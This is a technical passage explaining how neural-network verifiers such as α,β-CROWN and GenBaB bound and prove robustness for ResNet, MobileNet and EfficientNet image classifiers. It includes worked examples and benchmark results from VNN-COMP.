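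The addition also affects the gradients used to adjust the weights during training. In one dimension, and leaving out the final ReLU, a block has derivative 1 + F′(x), while the same layers without the skip connection have derivative F′(x). If F′(x) is 0.1 in each of 50 blocks, the plain network has derivative 10⁻⁵⁰ and the residual network has derivative 1.1⁵⁰, about 117. However, Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients explained the failure of their plain networks, because batch normalisation already kept the gradients from becoming too small.

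ResNet-50 and its deeper variants use blocks of three convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution works on the smaller array, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the channels. Where a block changes the size of the array, a 1 × 1 convolution on the skip path gives the block's input the same shape as its output. Each network has a single max-pooling layer, near the start, and ends with average pooling and one fully connected layer.

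| Network | Layers with weights | Parameters | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 million | 13.6 million |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 million | 9.1 million |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 60 million | 20.5 million |

A deeper network can have fewer neurons. ResNet-50 has three times as many layers as VGG-16 but a third fewer ReLUs, because it shrinks the image to 56 × 56 positions before the first residual block.

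DenseNet (2016) also keeps earlier results available, but it places a layer's input and output side by side as separate channels instead of adding them. Each layer in a dense block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. Copying numbers is linear too, so a verifier can again handle it exactly, but the verifier must track many more connections between layers.

### Batch normalisation in a trained network

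ResNets apply batch normalisation after every convolution. During training, this operation subtracts the mean of each channel over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. It then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift t. After training, the network uses a stored mean μ and variance σ² instead, so all four numbers are constants and the operation is linear.

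If the preceding convolution computes Wx + b, and s = γ/√(σ² + δ), with a tiny constant δ that prevents division by zero, the two steps together give

s(Wx + b − μ) + t = (sW)x + s(b − μ) + t.

This is a convolution with weights sW and bias s(b − μ) + t. Suppose a neuron computes 2x + 1, the stored mean is 5, the standard deviation is 4, γ is 2 and t is 3. Then s = 0.5, and the result is 0.5(2x + 1 − 5) + 3 = x + 1. A verifier can make this replacement once, before it starts, and then has no batch normalisation to handle.

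Folding requires the normalisation to come directly after the linear layer. In DenseNet, the normalisation comes after the channels are concatenated, and each later layer rescales the same channel by a different factor, so no single change to the original convolution can reproduce all of these factors. The verifier therefore keeps the normalisation as a separate linear layer, which takes a little more computation but adds no approximation error.

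### What a skip connection does to bounds

A block with one input, a branch that computes −0.5x and no ReLU is enough to show the problem:

y = x − 0.5x, with x in [−1, 1].

The true range of y is [−0.5, 0.5], since y = 0.5x. The interval method bounds the skip path by [−1, 1] and the branch by [−0.5, 0.5], then adds the two intervals to get [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true range. Reaching either endpoint would require x to be 1 on one path and −1 on the other.

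The error multiplies with each block. After eight such blocks, the true half-width is 0.5⁸, about 0.004, while the interval half-width is 1.5⁸, about 25.6. The interval is therefore 3⁸, or 6,561, times too wide. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, and at the same rate its interval would be 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, times too wide.

This example is an unfavourable case. If the branch computes +0.5x, both methods give [−1.5, 1.5], so the addition loses no precision. In a block with many neurons, the i-th output is x_i plus a weighted sum of all the inputs. The two paths can cancel only in the x_i term, and only if its weight in the branch is negative. If the branch is linear and the verifier has its combined weights, the addition therefore widens the interval by at most twice the half-width of x_i on each side. The convolutions inside the branch usually widen it more than this, for the same reason as in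 VGG-16.

Backward linear bounds keep the dependency. The verifier starts with y and a coefficient of 1, then follows both paths back from the addition. The skip path brings the coefficient 1 back to x, and the branch brings back 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5. The verifier adds these coefficients to get 0.5x and only then inserts the range of x, which gives the exact answer, [−0.5, 0.5]. For a whole layer, the coefficients form a matrix A. If the verifier's linear bound for the branch has the matrix M, the coefficients of the block's input are A + AM. The verifier has to store A until it has worked through the branch, but the skip connection itself causes no error.

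GPUPoly, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2021, computes backward linear bounds on a GPU. It proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds, without case splitting. The network classified small CIFAR-10 images and had been trained to make such proofs succeed. Depth alone therefore does not prevent linear bounds from proving robustness. For networks with less favourable training, the bounds still lose precision at unstable ReLUs, and later work has concentrated on reducing that loss.

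### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Plain CROWN sets the slope λ of an unstable ReLU's lower line to 1 if the upper bound u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines, but it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

Take the block y = x − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 0.9]. It equals x for negative x and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds 0. To bound y from above, the verifier needs a lower line for the ReLU, and ReLU(x) ≥ λx gives

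y ≤ (1 − λ)x ≤ 0.9(1 − λ).

Since 0.9 is less than 1, CROWN's rule sets λ to 0, which gives a bound of 0.9. Setting λ to 1 gives the exact bound, 0. Without the skip connection, y = −ReLU(x) and the bound is y ≤ −λx ≤ λ, so the best slope is 0 even though the neuron and its range are the same.

α-CROWN instead tunes the slopes, which its developers call α, for a set number of steps. Every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and remain sound. The best slopes for one class score may be poor for another, and the bounds on hidden neurons call for slopes of their own. α-CROWN therefore keeps many slopes for each ReLU.

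The separate contribution of tuning the slopes is difficult to isolate on residual networks, but results in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) give an upper limit. Davis, Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which leave out images that plain CROWN can verify. With its standard branching rule, the tool settled 112 of 200 CIFAR-100 properties, and 90 of these were proofs that needed branching. The other 22 were counterexamples or proofs from the initial bounds. The same calculation for TinyImageNet leaves 13 of 129. Tuning the slopes without branching can therefore account for at most 22 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 13 on TinyImageNet.

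### β-CROWN: using the split in the bounds

Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation and gives the verifier a constraint on the inputs. Plain bound propagation cannot use this constraint, because its last step maximises a linear function over the whole input box, including points that violate the constraint.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and the verifier has split on a neuron that receives x₁ + x₂. In the case where this neuron is inactive, let back-substitution give the upper bound x₁ + 0.5x₂. Over the whole box the largest value is 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But the neuron would be active there. Since x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 in this case, the term −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative for β ≥ 0, and the verifier may add it to an upper bound:

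f ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 0.5, this becomes f ≤ 0.5x₁ ≤ 0.5. This lowers the bound from 1.5 to 0.5, the largest value x₁ + 0.5x₂ can take under the constraint.

In a deep network, the verifier adds such a term at the layer of each split neuron and carries it back through the earlier layers with the other coefficients. It tunes all the β values and the slopes together. If the splits contradict one another and no input fits the case, increasing the β values can often lower the bound enough to close that case.

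A linear programming solver can handle the same constraints, but it is slow and does not run well on a GPU. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduced verification time by up to three orders of magnitude compared with branch and bound using such a solver, on a commonly used set of CIFAR-10 problems that is not specific to residual networks. In the runs by Davis and colleagues on residual networks, 90 CIFAR-100 and 116 TinyImageNet proofs needed branching, which indicates how important this step is.

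### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes impossible combinations of neuron values from a relaxation. The ReLU triangle constrains each neuron separately, while a cut can constrain several neurons together.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from cases the verifier has already closed. Let sᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is inactive. A counterexample then cannot have this combination, so it must satisfy

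s₁ + (1 − s₂) + s₃ ≤ 2.

This cut does not help within the same search, because every other open case already differs from the closed one in at least one of the three states. It becomes useful if the verifier can shorten it. If the proof also works without fixing neuron 2, the cut becomes s₁ + s₃ ≤ 1, which also applies to cases where neuron 2 is active. The shorter cut also tightens the relaxation, because it excludes some fractional states that the triangle in effect allows, such as s₁ = s₃ = 0.75.

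BICCOS gives each neuron on a closed path an influence score, uses the scores to strengthen the cuts, and searches several trees of cases to find more cuts. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, got its cuts from a mixed integer programming solver, a general tool for problems that combine continuous and whole-number variables. Such solvers are too slow for large networks.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on the same hardware. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 72 properties, the solver's cuts raised the number of proofs from 60 to 63 and the average time per proof from 9 to 18 seconds. BICCOS also reached 63 proofs, averaging 17 seconds each. On the larger benchmarks, for which there are no results with the solver's cuts, BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 119 to 121 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 138 on TinyImageNet.

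### Clip-and-Verify: updating the hidden bounds

α,β-CROWN computes the bounds l and u of all hidden neurons at the start, and until 2025 it normally kept them for the whole search. Within a case, however, the inputs are more restricted, so the original bounds are looser than necessary. Recomputing them for every case is expensive. In an example that Zhou and colleagues give, with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, it can take 10 seconds per case.

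The method reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. If a case requires a neuron to be active, the neuron's linear upper bound must be at least 0 on every input in that case. This gives a linear constraint on the pixels, which the method uses in two ways.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.5, so the box shrinks to [0.5, 1] in each dimension. If another neuron receives x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, its input ranges over [−3.2, 0.8] on the original box and [−0.2, 0.8] on the smaller one. The neuron is still unstable, but its triangle is much smaller. In the three-layer example, updating all the hidden bounds this way takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

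Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to one neuron's bound. Since x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, the neuron's input is at least 0.3, so the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. Like β-CROWN, complete clipping uses a multiplier for the constraint. It finds the best value exactly by sorting the points at which a coefficient changes sign. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one round on a GPU took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations. Complete clipping still takes too much computation to use on every neuron in a large network, so the verifier applies it only to the neurons whose bounds it estimates will matter most.

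Shrinking the box works best with few inputs. The constraint x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0 removes half of the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, but for n ≥ 2 it does not narrow the range of any single input, because the others can always compensate. On a control problem with a handful of inputs, clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%. For the residual networks, whose inputs number in the thousands, Zhou and colleagues relied on complete clipping and obtained smaller gains:

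| Properties proved | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-100 ResNets | TinyImageNet ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| β-CROWN with BICCOS cuts | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| β-CROWN with clipping and cuts | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 72 | 168 | 157 |

The upper limit excludes properties with known counterexamples. Together, clipping and cuts reduced undecided properties from 49 to 37 on CIFAR-100 and from 22 to 13 on TinyImageNet. Clipping contributed more than cuts on both benchmarks, and the two combine well. The average proof on these benchmarks took between 7 and 11 seconds against a limit of 100 seconds, so most proof attempts either succeed early or do not succeed in the time allowed.

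### Lookahead: choosing the next neuron to split

The order of the splits affects how many cases the verifier must examine. A poor choice at the top of the tree is especially wasteful, because the verifier then repeats much of the same work in both halves. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), uses a quick estimate to select a few promising neurons, computes the bounds that result from splitting each one, and chooses the split with the best bounds.

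Davis and colleagues extend the trial to two levels. For each of 15 candidates, the verifier splits on the candidate, splits each half again on another neuron, and scores the results. If the two halves receive the scores S⁺ and S⁻, the candidate's own score rises by half of

S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

Scores of 9 and 1 give about 0.8, while 5 and 5 give about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a proof has to close both halves, and progress in only one leaves the other nearly as hard as before. The trials take a lot of computation, so the verifier uses them only for the first five rounds of branching and then returns to FSB.

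For proofs that needed branching, the results on residual networks were:

| Benchmark | Proofs with FSB | Proofs with lookahead | Mean time with FSB | Mean time with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 90 | 90 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s |

Lookahead saved between 8% and 16% of the time but produced only two additional proofs, as one would expect if the number of cases grows exponentially. When each further level of splits doubles the work, a 16% saving leaves time for about a quarter of a level. Using lookahead for one round or ten instead of five did not change the number of proofs. Davis and colleagues also report a 57% increase in solved instances, from 30 to 47, but with a different verifier, Marabou, on a benchmark without residual networks.

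### The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks

The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the competition's two main benchmarks for residual networks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 has photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has photographs of 64 × 64 in 200 classes. The TinyImageNet properties involve 9,408 input values, corresponding to a crop of 56 × 56 pixels in three colours.

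Both CIFAR-100 networks have eight residual blocks and two fully connected layers, and each comes with 100 images. The medium network has 17 convolutional layers. The large one has 19, which makes it almost identical to a standard ResNet-18. The TinyImageNet network has eight blocks and 17 convolutional layers, and its benchmark contains 200 images. The developers trained these networks with plain CROWN to make proofs easier, and used the same method to filter out easy images.

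In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues recorded these results:

| Tool | CIFAR-100 proved | CIFAR-100 counterexamples | TinyImageNet proved | TinyImageNet counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 137 | 38 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 116 | 37 |
| PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 68 | 35 |
| CORA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The table omits NNV. NNV claimed 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, and the organisers counted 19 of them as wrong after allowing for rounding. They also penalised NeuralSAT for four answers on CIFAR-100 and one on TinyImageNet.

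α,β-CROWN settled 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and 175 of the 200 TinyImageNet properties. The 71 open CIFAR-100 properties probably include a few false ones. The developers had kept about 36 images with known counterexamples, and the tool found 29. Most of the rest are properties for which neither an attack nor a proof succeeded in time.

TinyImageNet has three times as many input values and twice as many classes as the other benchmark, yet the tool settled more of its properties. Input size is a poor predictor of difficulty here. The filtering may explain part of the difference if it left harder images in one benchmark than in the other.

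Both benchmarks also use small ResNets, with eight blocks each, compared with 16 in ResNet-50 and 50 in ResNet-152. The standard versions of those larger networks take 224 × 224 pixel images. A score of 87.5% on TinyImageNet is weak evidence that the same method would work at that scale.

### Why memory runs out before the weights do

For deeper ResNets, memory may become a limit before computing time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured what α,β-CROWN stored while it analysed the CIFAR-100 networks. For one property of the large network, the weights took up about 95 MB and the slope variables of α-CROWN took up more than 4 GB. The verifier proved this property from its initial bounds, so these figures include no memory for branching.

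The sources give different sizes for this network. At four bytes per weight, 95 MB is about 24 million parameters, but Kaulen and colleagues list 2.5 to 3.8 million for the two CIFAR-100 networks. The higher figure is more plausible, since Davis and colleagues give a range of 14.4 to 31.6 million for the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks they tested. With the lower figure, the ratio of slopes to weights would be even larger.

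The slopes take up so much memory because α-CROWN can use a different set for each bound it computes. It needs roughly one slope per unstable ReLU per bound, and branching multiplies that total by the number of cases the GPU processes together. In a digit-recognition network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at a time.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to save memory by dividing the weights between two GPUs and assembling each layer's weights only when the verifier needed them. The bounds remained identical to the last bit. Peak memory on each GPU fell from 960 MB to 930 MB for the medium CIFAR-100 network, but rose from 4,611 MB to 4,642 MB for the large one because communication between the GPUs needed more memory than the division saved. They conclude that future tools should divide the slopes instead.

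A ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 images has about 557,000 ReLUs, and ResNet-50 at full image size has 16 times as many. If the number of hidden bounds grew by the same factor, the slopes would need about 260 times as much memory, or roughly 1 TB. A verifier can reduce memory use by sharing slopes between several bounds, but this loosens the bounds. A smaller ε also helps because it leaves fewer unstable neurons.

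## MobileNet and EfficientNet: cheaper convolutions, smooth activations and gating

MobileNet and EfficientNet are families of convolutional networks that Google researchers designed to reach high accuracy with few parameters and little arithmetic. The original 2017 MobileNet has about 3% as many parameters as VGG-16 and is nearly as accurate on ImageNet. The smaller size helps much less with verification, because the number of activations falls far less than the number of parameters. EfficientNet, from 2019, also replaces ReLU with a curved activation function and multiplies activations by one another. A verifier can reduce a ReLU network to linear cases by splitting each ReLU at zero, but this does not work for curves or products.

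### Depthwise separable convolution

A standard convolution combines neighbouring positions and mixes channels in one step. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, split this work between two layers. A depthwise convolution applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel separately, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each position using 1 × 1 filters. Together they form a depthwise separable convolution.

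With 256 input and 256 output channels, a standard 3 × 3 layer has 3·3·256·256 = 589,824 weights. The depthwise layer has 3·3·256 = 2,304 and the pointwise layer has 256·256 = 65,536, for a total of 67,840, less than an eighth as many. The amount of arithmetic falls by the same factor because both designs use each weight once per position.

The number of outputs does not fall. The layer still produces 256 numbers at each position, and MobileNet applies a ReLU after the depthwise layer as well as after the pointwise one. A verifier therefore has to bound 512 ReLUs per position instead of 256. Howard and colleagues also trained a MobileNet with standard convolutions, which extends the comparison to a whole network. The activation counts below follow from the published layer sizes:

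| Network | Parameters | Activations to bound | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet with standard convolutions | 29.3 million | 3.1 million ReLUs | 71.7% |
| MobileNet | 4.2 million | 5.0 million ReLUs | 70.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 6.1 million ReLU6s | 72.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 6.2 million SiLUs, 2.3 million products | 77.1% |

Separable convolutions removed 86% of the parameters and added 62% more ReLUs.

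Depthwise separable convolutions widen interval bounds a little less than standard ones. By the random-weight estimate used for VGG-16, a standard layer with 256 channels widens intervals by a factor of √(2,304/π), about 27. The depthwise layer widens them by √(9/π), about 1.7, and the pointwise layer by √(256/π), about 9, for a combined factor of about 15. Over MobileNet's 13 such pairs, though, the widths would still grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

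### Inverted bottlenecks

*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) reversed the shape of ResNet-50's blocks, which are narrowest in the middle. In its inverted bottleneck, a 1 × 1 convolution expands the input to six times as many channels (from 64 to 384, for example), a depthwise convolution filters them, and another 1 × 1 convolution reduces their number again. When the input and output have the same shape, a skip connection adds the input to the output. The last convolution has no activation function, because a ReLU on so few channels destroys information. Adding a ReLU there lowered accuracy by several percent.

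A block that keeps the grid the same size produces 12 activations for each number that enters it, six after the expansion and six after the depthwise layer. This is why MobileNetV2 has fewer parameters than MobileNet but about a fifth more activations.

A phone can avoid storing the whole expanded array because the depthwise layer treats each channel separately. It can compute one expanded channel, add its contribution to the output, and discard it before starting the next. A verifier that uses linear bounds cannot save memory this way, because it needs the lower bound, upper bound and slopes of every expanded neuron each time it substitutes backwards through the block.

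MobileNetV2 uses ReLU6, min(max(0, x), 6), which is piecewise linear with kinks at 0 and 6. A verifier can represent it exactly by splitting a neuron's input range at those two points. If the input's upper bound is below 6, ReLU6 is the same as an ordinary ReLU.

### Compound scaling

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, looked for the best way to enlarge a network when more computation is available. They began with EfficientNet-B0, a small network that an automated search had assembled from inverted bottlenecks. A single number φ then controls three dimensions at once:

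depth = 1.2^φ, width = 1.1^φ, image resolution = 1.15^φ.

Width here means the number of channels, and resolution means the length of the image's side. The amount of arithmetic in a convolutional network grows in proportion to the depth, the square of the width and the square of the resolution. Increasing φ by 1 therefore multiplies the arithmetic by 1.2 · 1.1² · 1.15², or about 1.9. Tan and Le found the three constants with a small grid search on B0 and kept them for the larger networks.

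To test the method, they enlarged B0 to between 1.8 and 1.9 billion operations in four ways. More depth alone gave a top-1 accuracy of 79.0%, more width 78.9% and higher resolution 79.1%. Enlarging all three gave 81.1%. The largest model, B7, reached 84.3% with 66 million parameters. The best earlier convolutional network had the same accuracy with 557 million.

Under this rule, activations grow faster than parameters. The number of activations is proportional to depth times width times the square of the resolution, so each step multiplies it by about 1.75, while the number of parameters grows by a factor of 1.45. B7 requires 95 times as much arithmetic as B0, which corresponds to about seven steps. It has 12 times as many parameters as B0 but roughly 50 times as many activations, around 300 million in total.

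### SiLU and squeeze-and-excitation

EfficientNet's activation function is the sigmoid linear unit,

SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU is close to x for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. It is smooth but not monotone, falling to a minimum of about −0.28 at x = −1.28 before it rises. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) introduced a version with an adjustable factor, x·σ(βx), called swish, and SiLU is the case β = 1. In the trained networks examined there, a large share of the inputs lay between −5 and 0, where the curve dips, so a verifier will often have to handle the dip.

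EfficientNet's inverted bottlenecks also contain squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which strengthen some channels and weaken others depending on the image. As *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) defines the block, it averages each channel over all positions to get a list z with one number per channel. Two small fully connected layers turn z into a list of gates,

s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁z)),

and the block multiplies every number in channel c by the gate s_c, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding these blocks to ResNet-50 increased its arithmetic by 0.26% and its parameters by about 2.5 million, and brought its accuracy close to that of ResNet-101, which needs almost twice the arithmetic.

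Squeeze-and-excitation blocks complicate verification in two ways. First, multiplying by a fixed weight is linear, but the gate and the activation it multiplies both vary with the image. EfficientNet-B0 contains about 2.3 million of these nonlinear products. Second, the gate depends on an average over all positions, so a change to one pixel reaches every position after the block, whereas in VGG-16 it leaves most early neurons constant. The effect at distant positions may be tiny, since the average in B0's first block covers 12,544 positions, but the verifier can no longer treat those neurons as constants.

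*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) added squeeze-and-excitation to the MobileNet line, with a hidden layer a quarter as wide as the expanded array. MobileNetV3 also replaces the sigmoid and swish with functions that need less computation. *A Lightweight Domain Adaptive Absolute Pose Regressor Using Barlow Twins Objective* (2022) gives their formulas. Hard-sigmoid is ReLU6(x + 3)/6, which is piecewise linear. Hard-swish is x · ReLU6(x + 3)/6, which is the parabola x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3. A verifier therefore still has to handle a curved activation, as well as the multiplications in the gates.

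In *MobileNetV4*, Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024) returned to simpler components for speed. They found that the signal processors in phones support squeeze-and-excitation, GELU (a smooth activation similar to SiLU) and layer normalisation poorly, and preferred ReLU and batch normalisation. Their block is an inverted bottleneck with two optional depthwise convolutions, one before the expansion and one after it, and an automated search decides which to include at each stage. The smallest model reaches 73.8% on ImageNet with 3.8 million parameters. ReLU and batch normalisation also suit verifiers, although Qin and colleagues did not choose them for that purpose. Their most accurate models, however, add attention layers, which again multiply activations by one another. Gating is also still used elsewhere. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) builds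 on both the original squeeze-and-excitation block and a lighter variant that computes the gates with a one-dimensional convolution, and both keep the sigmoid and the multiplication.

### Bounding SiLU with chords and tangents

A verifier can enclose a curve between two straight lines, as it does with a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input lies in [−2, 2]. SiLU is convex there, meaning that it bends upwards throughout, so the chord joining its two end points lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it. The end values are SiLU(−2) = −0.238 and SiLU(2) = 1.762, and the tangent at 0 is x/2. This gives

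x/2 ≤ SiLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 0.762.

For a ReLU on the same interval, a lower line of the same slope gives x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1. At this stage, SiLU's relaxation is tighter than ReLU's.

Splitting at zero reverses the comparison. Each half of the ReLU is a straight line, so its error disappears. SiLU is still curved on both [−2, 0] and [0, 2], and the closest parallel lines that bound it on either half are 0.153 apart, a fifth of the original gap. Halving a short interval reduces the gap to about a quarter, but no finite number of splits removes it. The argument that branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks therefore does not extend to SiLU. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), exact verification for some smooth activations is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

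Smooth activations also have no equivalent of a stable neuron. A SiLU adds some error whenever its input can vary. The error is small when the input range is narrow, but each of B0's 6.2 million SiLUs can add to it.

On wider ranges the verifier has to choose its tangents more carefully, because SiLU bends downwards below about −2.4 and above 2.4. On [−8, 2], for example, the tangent at x = −2 is not a lower bound, because it reaches 0.31 at x = −8, where SiLU is almost 0. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, solve this problem for GELU, which is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the range crosses zero, the chord is always a valid upper line. For the lower line, they use binary search to find the two tangents that pass through the end points of the curve. Any tangent that touches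 the curve between those contact points is valid, and the verifier can tune the choice by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of ReLUs.

Deriving such rules for each new function takes work. *LinSyn* (2022) noted that existing tools could not handle many common activation functions, and presented a method that finds sound linear bounds automatically. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) adds slopes the verifier can tune, and applies to functions such as swish, GELU and Mish, where no simple formulas for the bounding lines are available.

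### Bounding a product with McCormick's inequalities

For a gate s and an activation x, the verifier needs linear bounds on z = s·x. Suppose s lies in [0, 1] and x in [−1, 1]. Since s and x + 1 are never negative, neither is their product, so

s(x + 1) ≥ 0, which gives z ≥ −s.

Multiplying the distances to the other bounds in the same way gives three more inequalities. The complete set, known as McCormick's inequalities, is

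z ≥ −s and z ≥ x + s − 1,
z ≤ s and z ≤ x − s + 1.

Together, these four bounds are the tightest possible linear bounds on the whole rectangle. They are exact along the edges and loosest in the middle. At s = 0.5 and x = 0, they allow any z from −0.5 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.

In general, the largest error on either side is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, which here is 1 · 2/4 = 0.5. If the gate could only vary between 0.6 and 0.7, the error would be at most 0.05, so gates add little error when the verifier has already bounded them tightly. Splitting s at 0.5 halves the error in each half, but the product becomes linear only if one factor is fixed.

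Backward bound propagation uses one lower and one upper line at a time, so each pair must be reduced to a single line. Shi and colleagues let the verifier use any weighted average of the two lines in a pair. For example, weighting the two lower bounds equally gives z ≥ x/2 − 1/2. The weights become parameters to tune, along with the ReLU slopes.

The inequalities do not account for any connection between the two factors, so they give looser bounds for SiLU, which a verifier could treat as the product x·σ(x). For x in [−2, 2], the sigmoid lies between 0.119 and 0.881. At x = 0, the inequalities then allow values from −0.762 to 0.762, while the chord and tangent allow only 0 to 0.762. The factors in a squeeze-and-excitation block are also connected, because the gate depends on the average of the channel it multiplies, but this connection passes through two more layers and cannot be handled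 as simply.

### GenBaB: branching on curves and products

Until recently, α,β-CROWN could compute bounds for many curved functions but could branch only on ReLUs. Shi and colleagues extended branching to general nonlinearities in GenBaB, which is now part of the tool. GenBaB splits a neuron's input range at a chosen point, computes new linear bounds for each half, and uses multipliers to include the split constraints in the bounds, as in β-CROWN. For a product, it can split the range of either factor.

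The choice of split point p matters because the midpoint is often poor. With inputs in [−1, 5], SiLU bends mostly near 0 and is almost straight above 3. Splitting at the midpoint, 2, leaves a gap of up to 0.44 between the chord and the curve on [−1, 2] and gains little on [2, 5]. GenBaB looks for the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides of p. It does this in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table. Building the table took 82 seconds for a GELU network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

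GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. During the initial analysis, it stores linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the pixels. To estimate the effect of splitting a neuron, it carries the output bound back to that neuron and inserts the stored bounds, which skips the layers between the neuron and the input. An earlier rule for ReLU networks discarded the linear terms at this point, which made its estimates less precise.

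Shi and colleagues tested the method on fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 1/255 and 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which an attack succeeded, then kept 100 per network. In the table, 4 × 100 means four layers with 100 neurons each:

| Network | Proved without branching | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
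| GELU, 4 × 200 | 33 | 65 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |

The refinements account for part of this gain. On the smallest GELU network, branching at midpoints with the older selection rule proved 64 properties. The new rule raised this to 74, and optimising the branching points raised it to 82. On the largest GELU network, the basic version proved 39, as many as the full method. The gain also depended on the radius. For GELU networks of 4 × 100, branching raised the number of proofs from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255. Gains on convolutional networks varied too. On a small CIFAR-10 ResNet with two residual blocks and GELU, proofs rose from 24 to 74. On two small digit-recognition CNNs, proofs rose only from 84 to 92 out of 100 with sigmoid activations and from 69 to 75 with tanh.

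The evidence for branching on products is weaker. On four small vision transformers, which contain ReLUs as well as products, divisions and exponentials, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242 out of at most 300. Branching on the ReLUs alone reached 235, so branching on the other operations added seven. On two LSTMs, recurrent networks that here classified CIFAR-10 images and contained sigmoids, tanh functions and products but no ReLUs, proofs rose from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 out of 100. Squeeze-and-excitation combines a sigmoid with a product much as an LSTM does, but none of these experiments included it or SiLU.

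### No proof yet for a full-sized MobileNet or EfficientNet

No deterministic verifier appears to have certified a full-sized MobileNet or EfficientNet. The closest comparison at the same image size is VGG-16, for which α,β-CROWN proved 17 properties in the 2025 competition. VGG-16 has 2.7 times as many ReLUs as MobileNet, and current tools can bound every operation in MobileNet, so proofs for MobileNet are probably feasible when ε is very small or only a few pixels change. The nearest precedent for EfficientNet is much smaller than EfficientNet itself. The largest fully connected GELU network in the GenBaB experiments has about 2,000 hidden neurons, while EfficientNet-B0 has some 3,000 times as many activations and also has gates.

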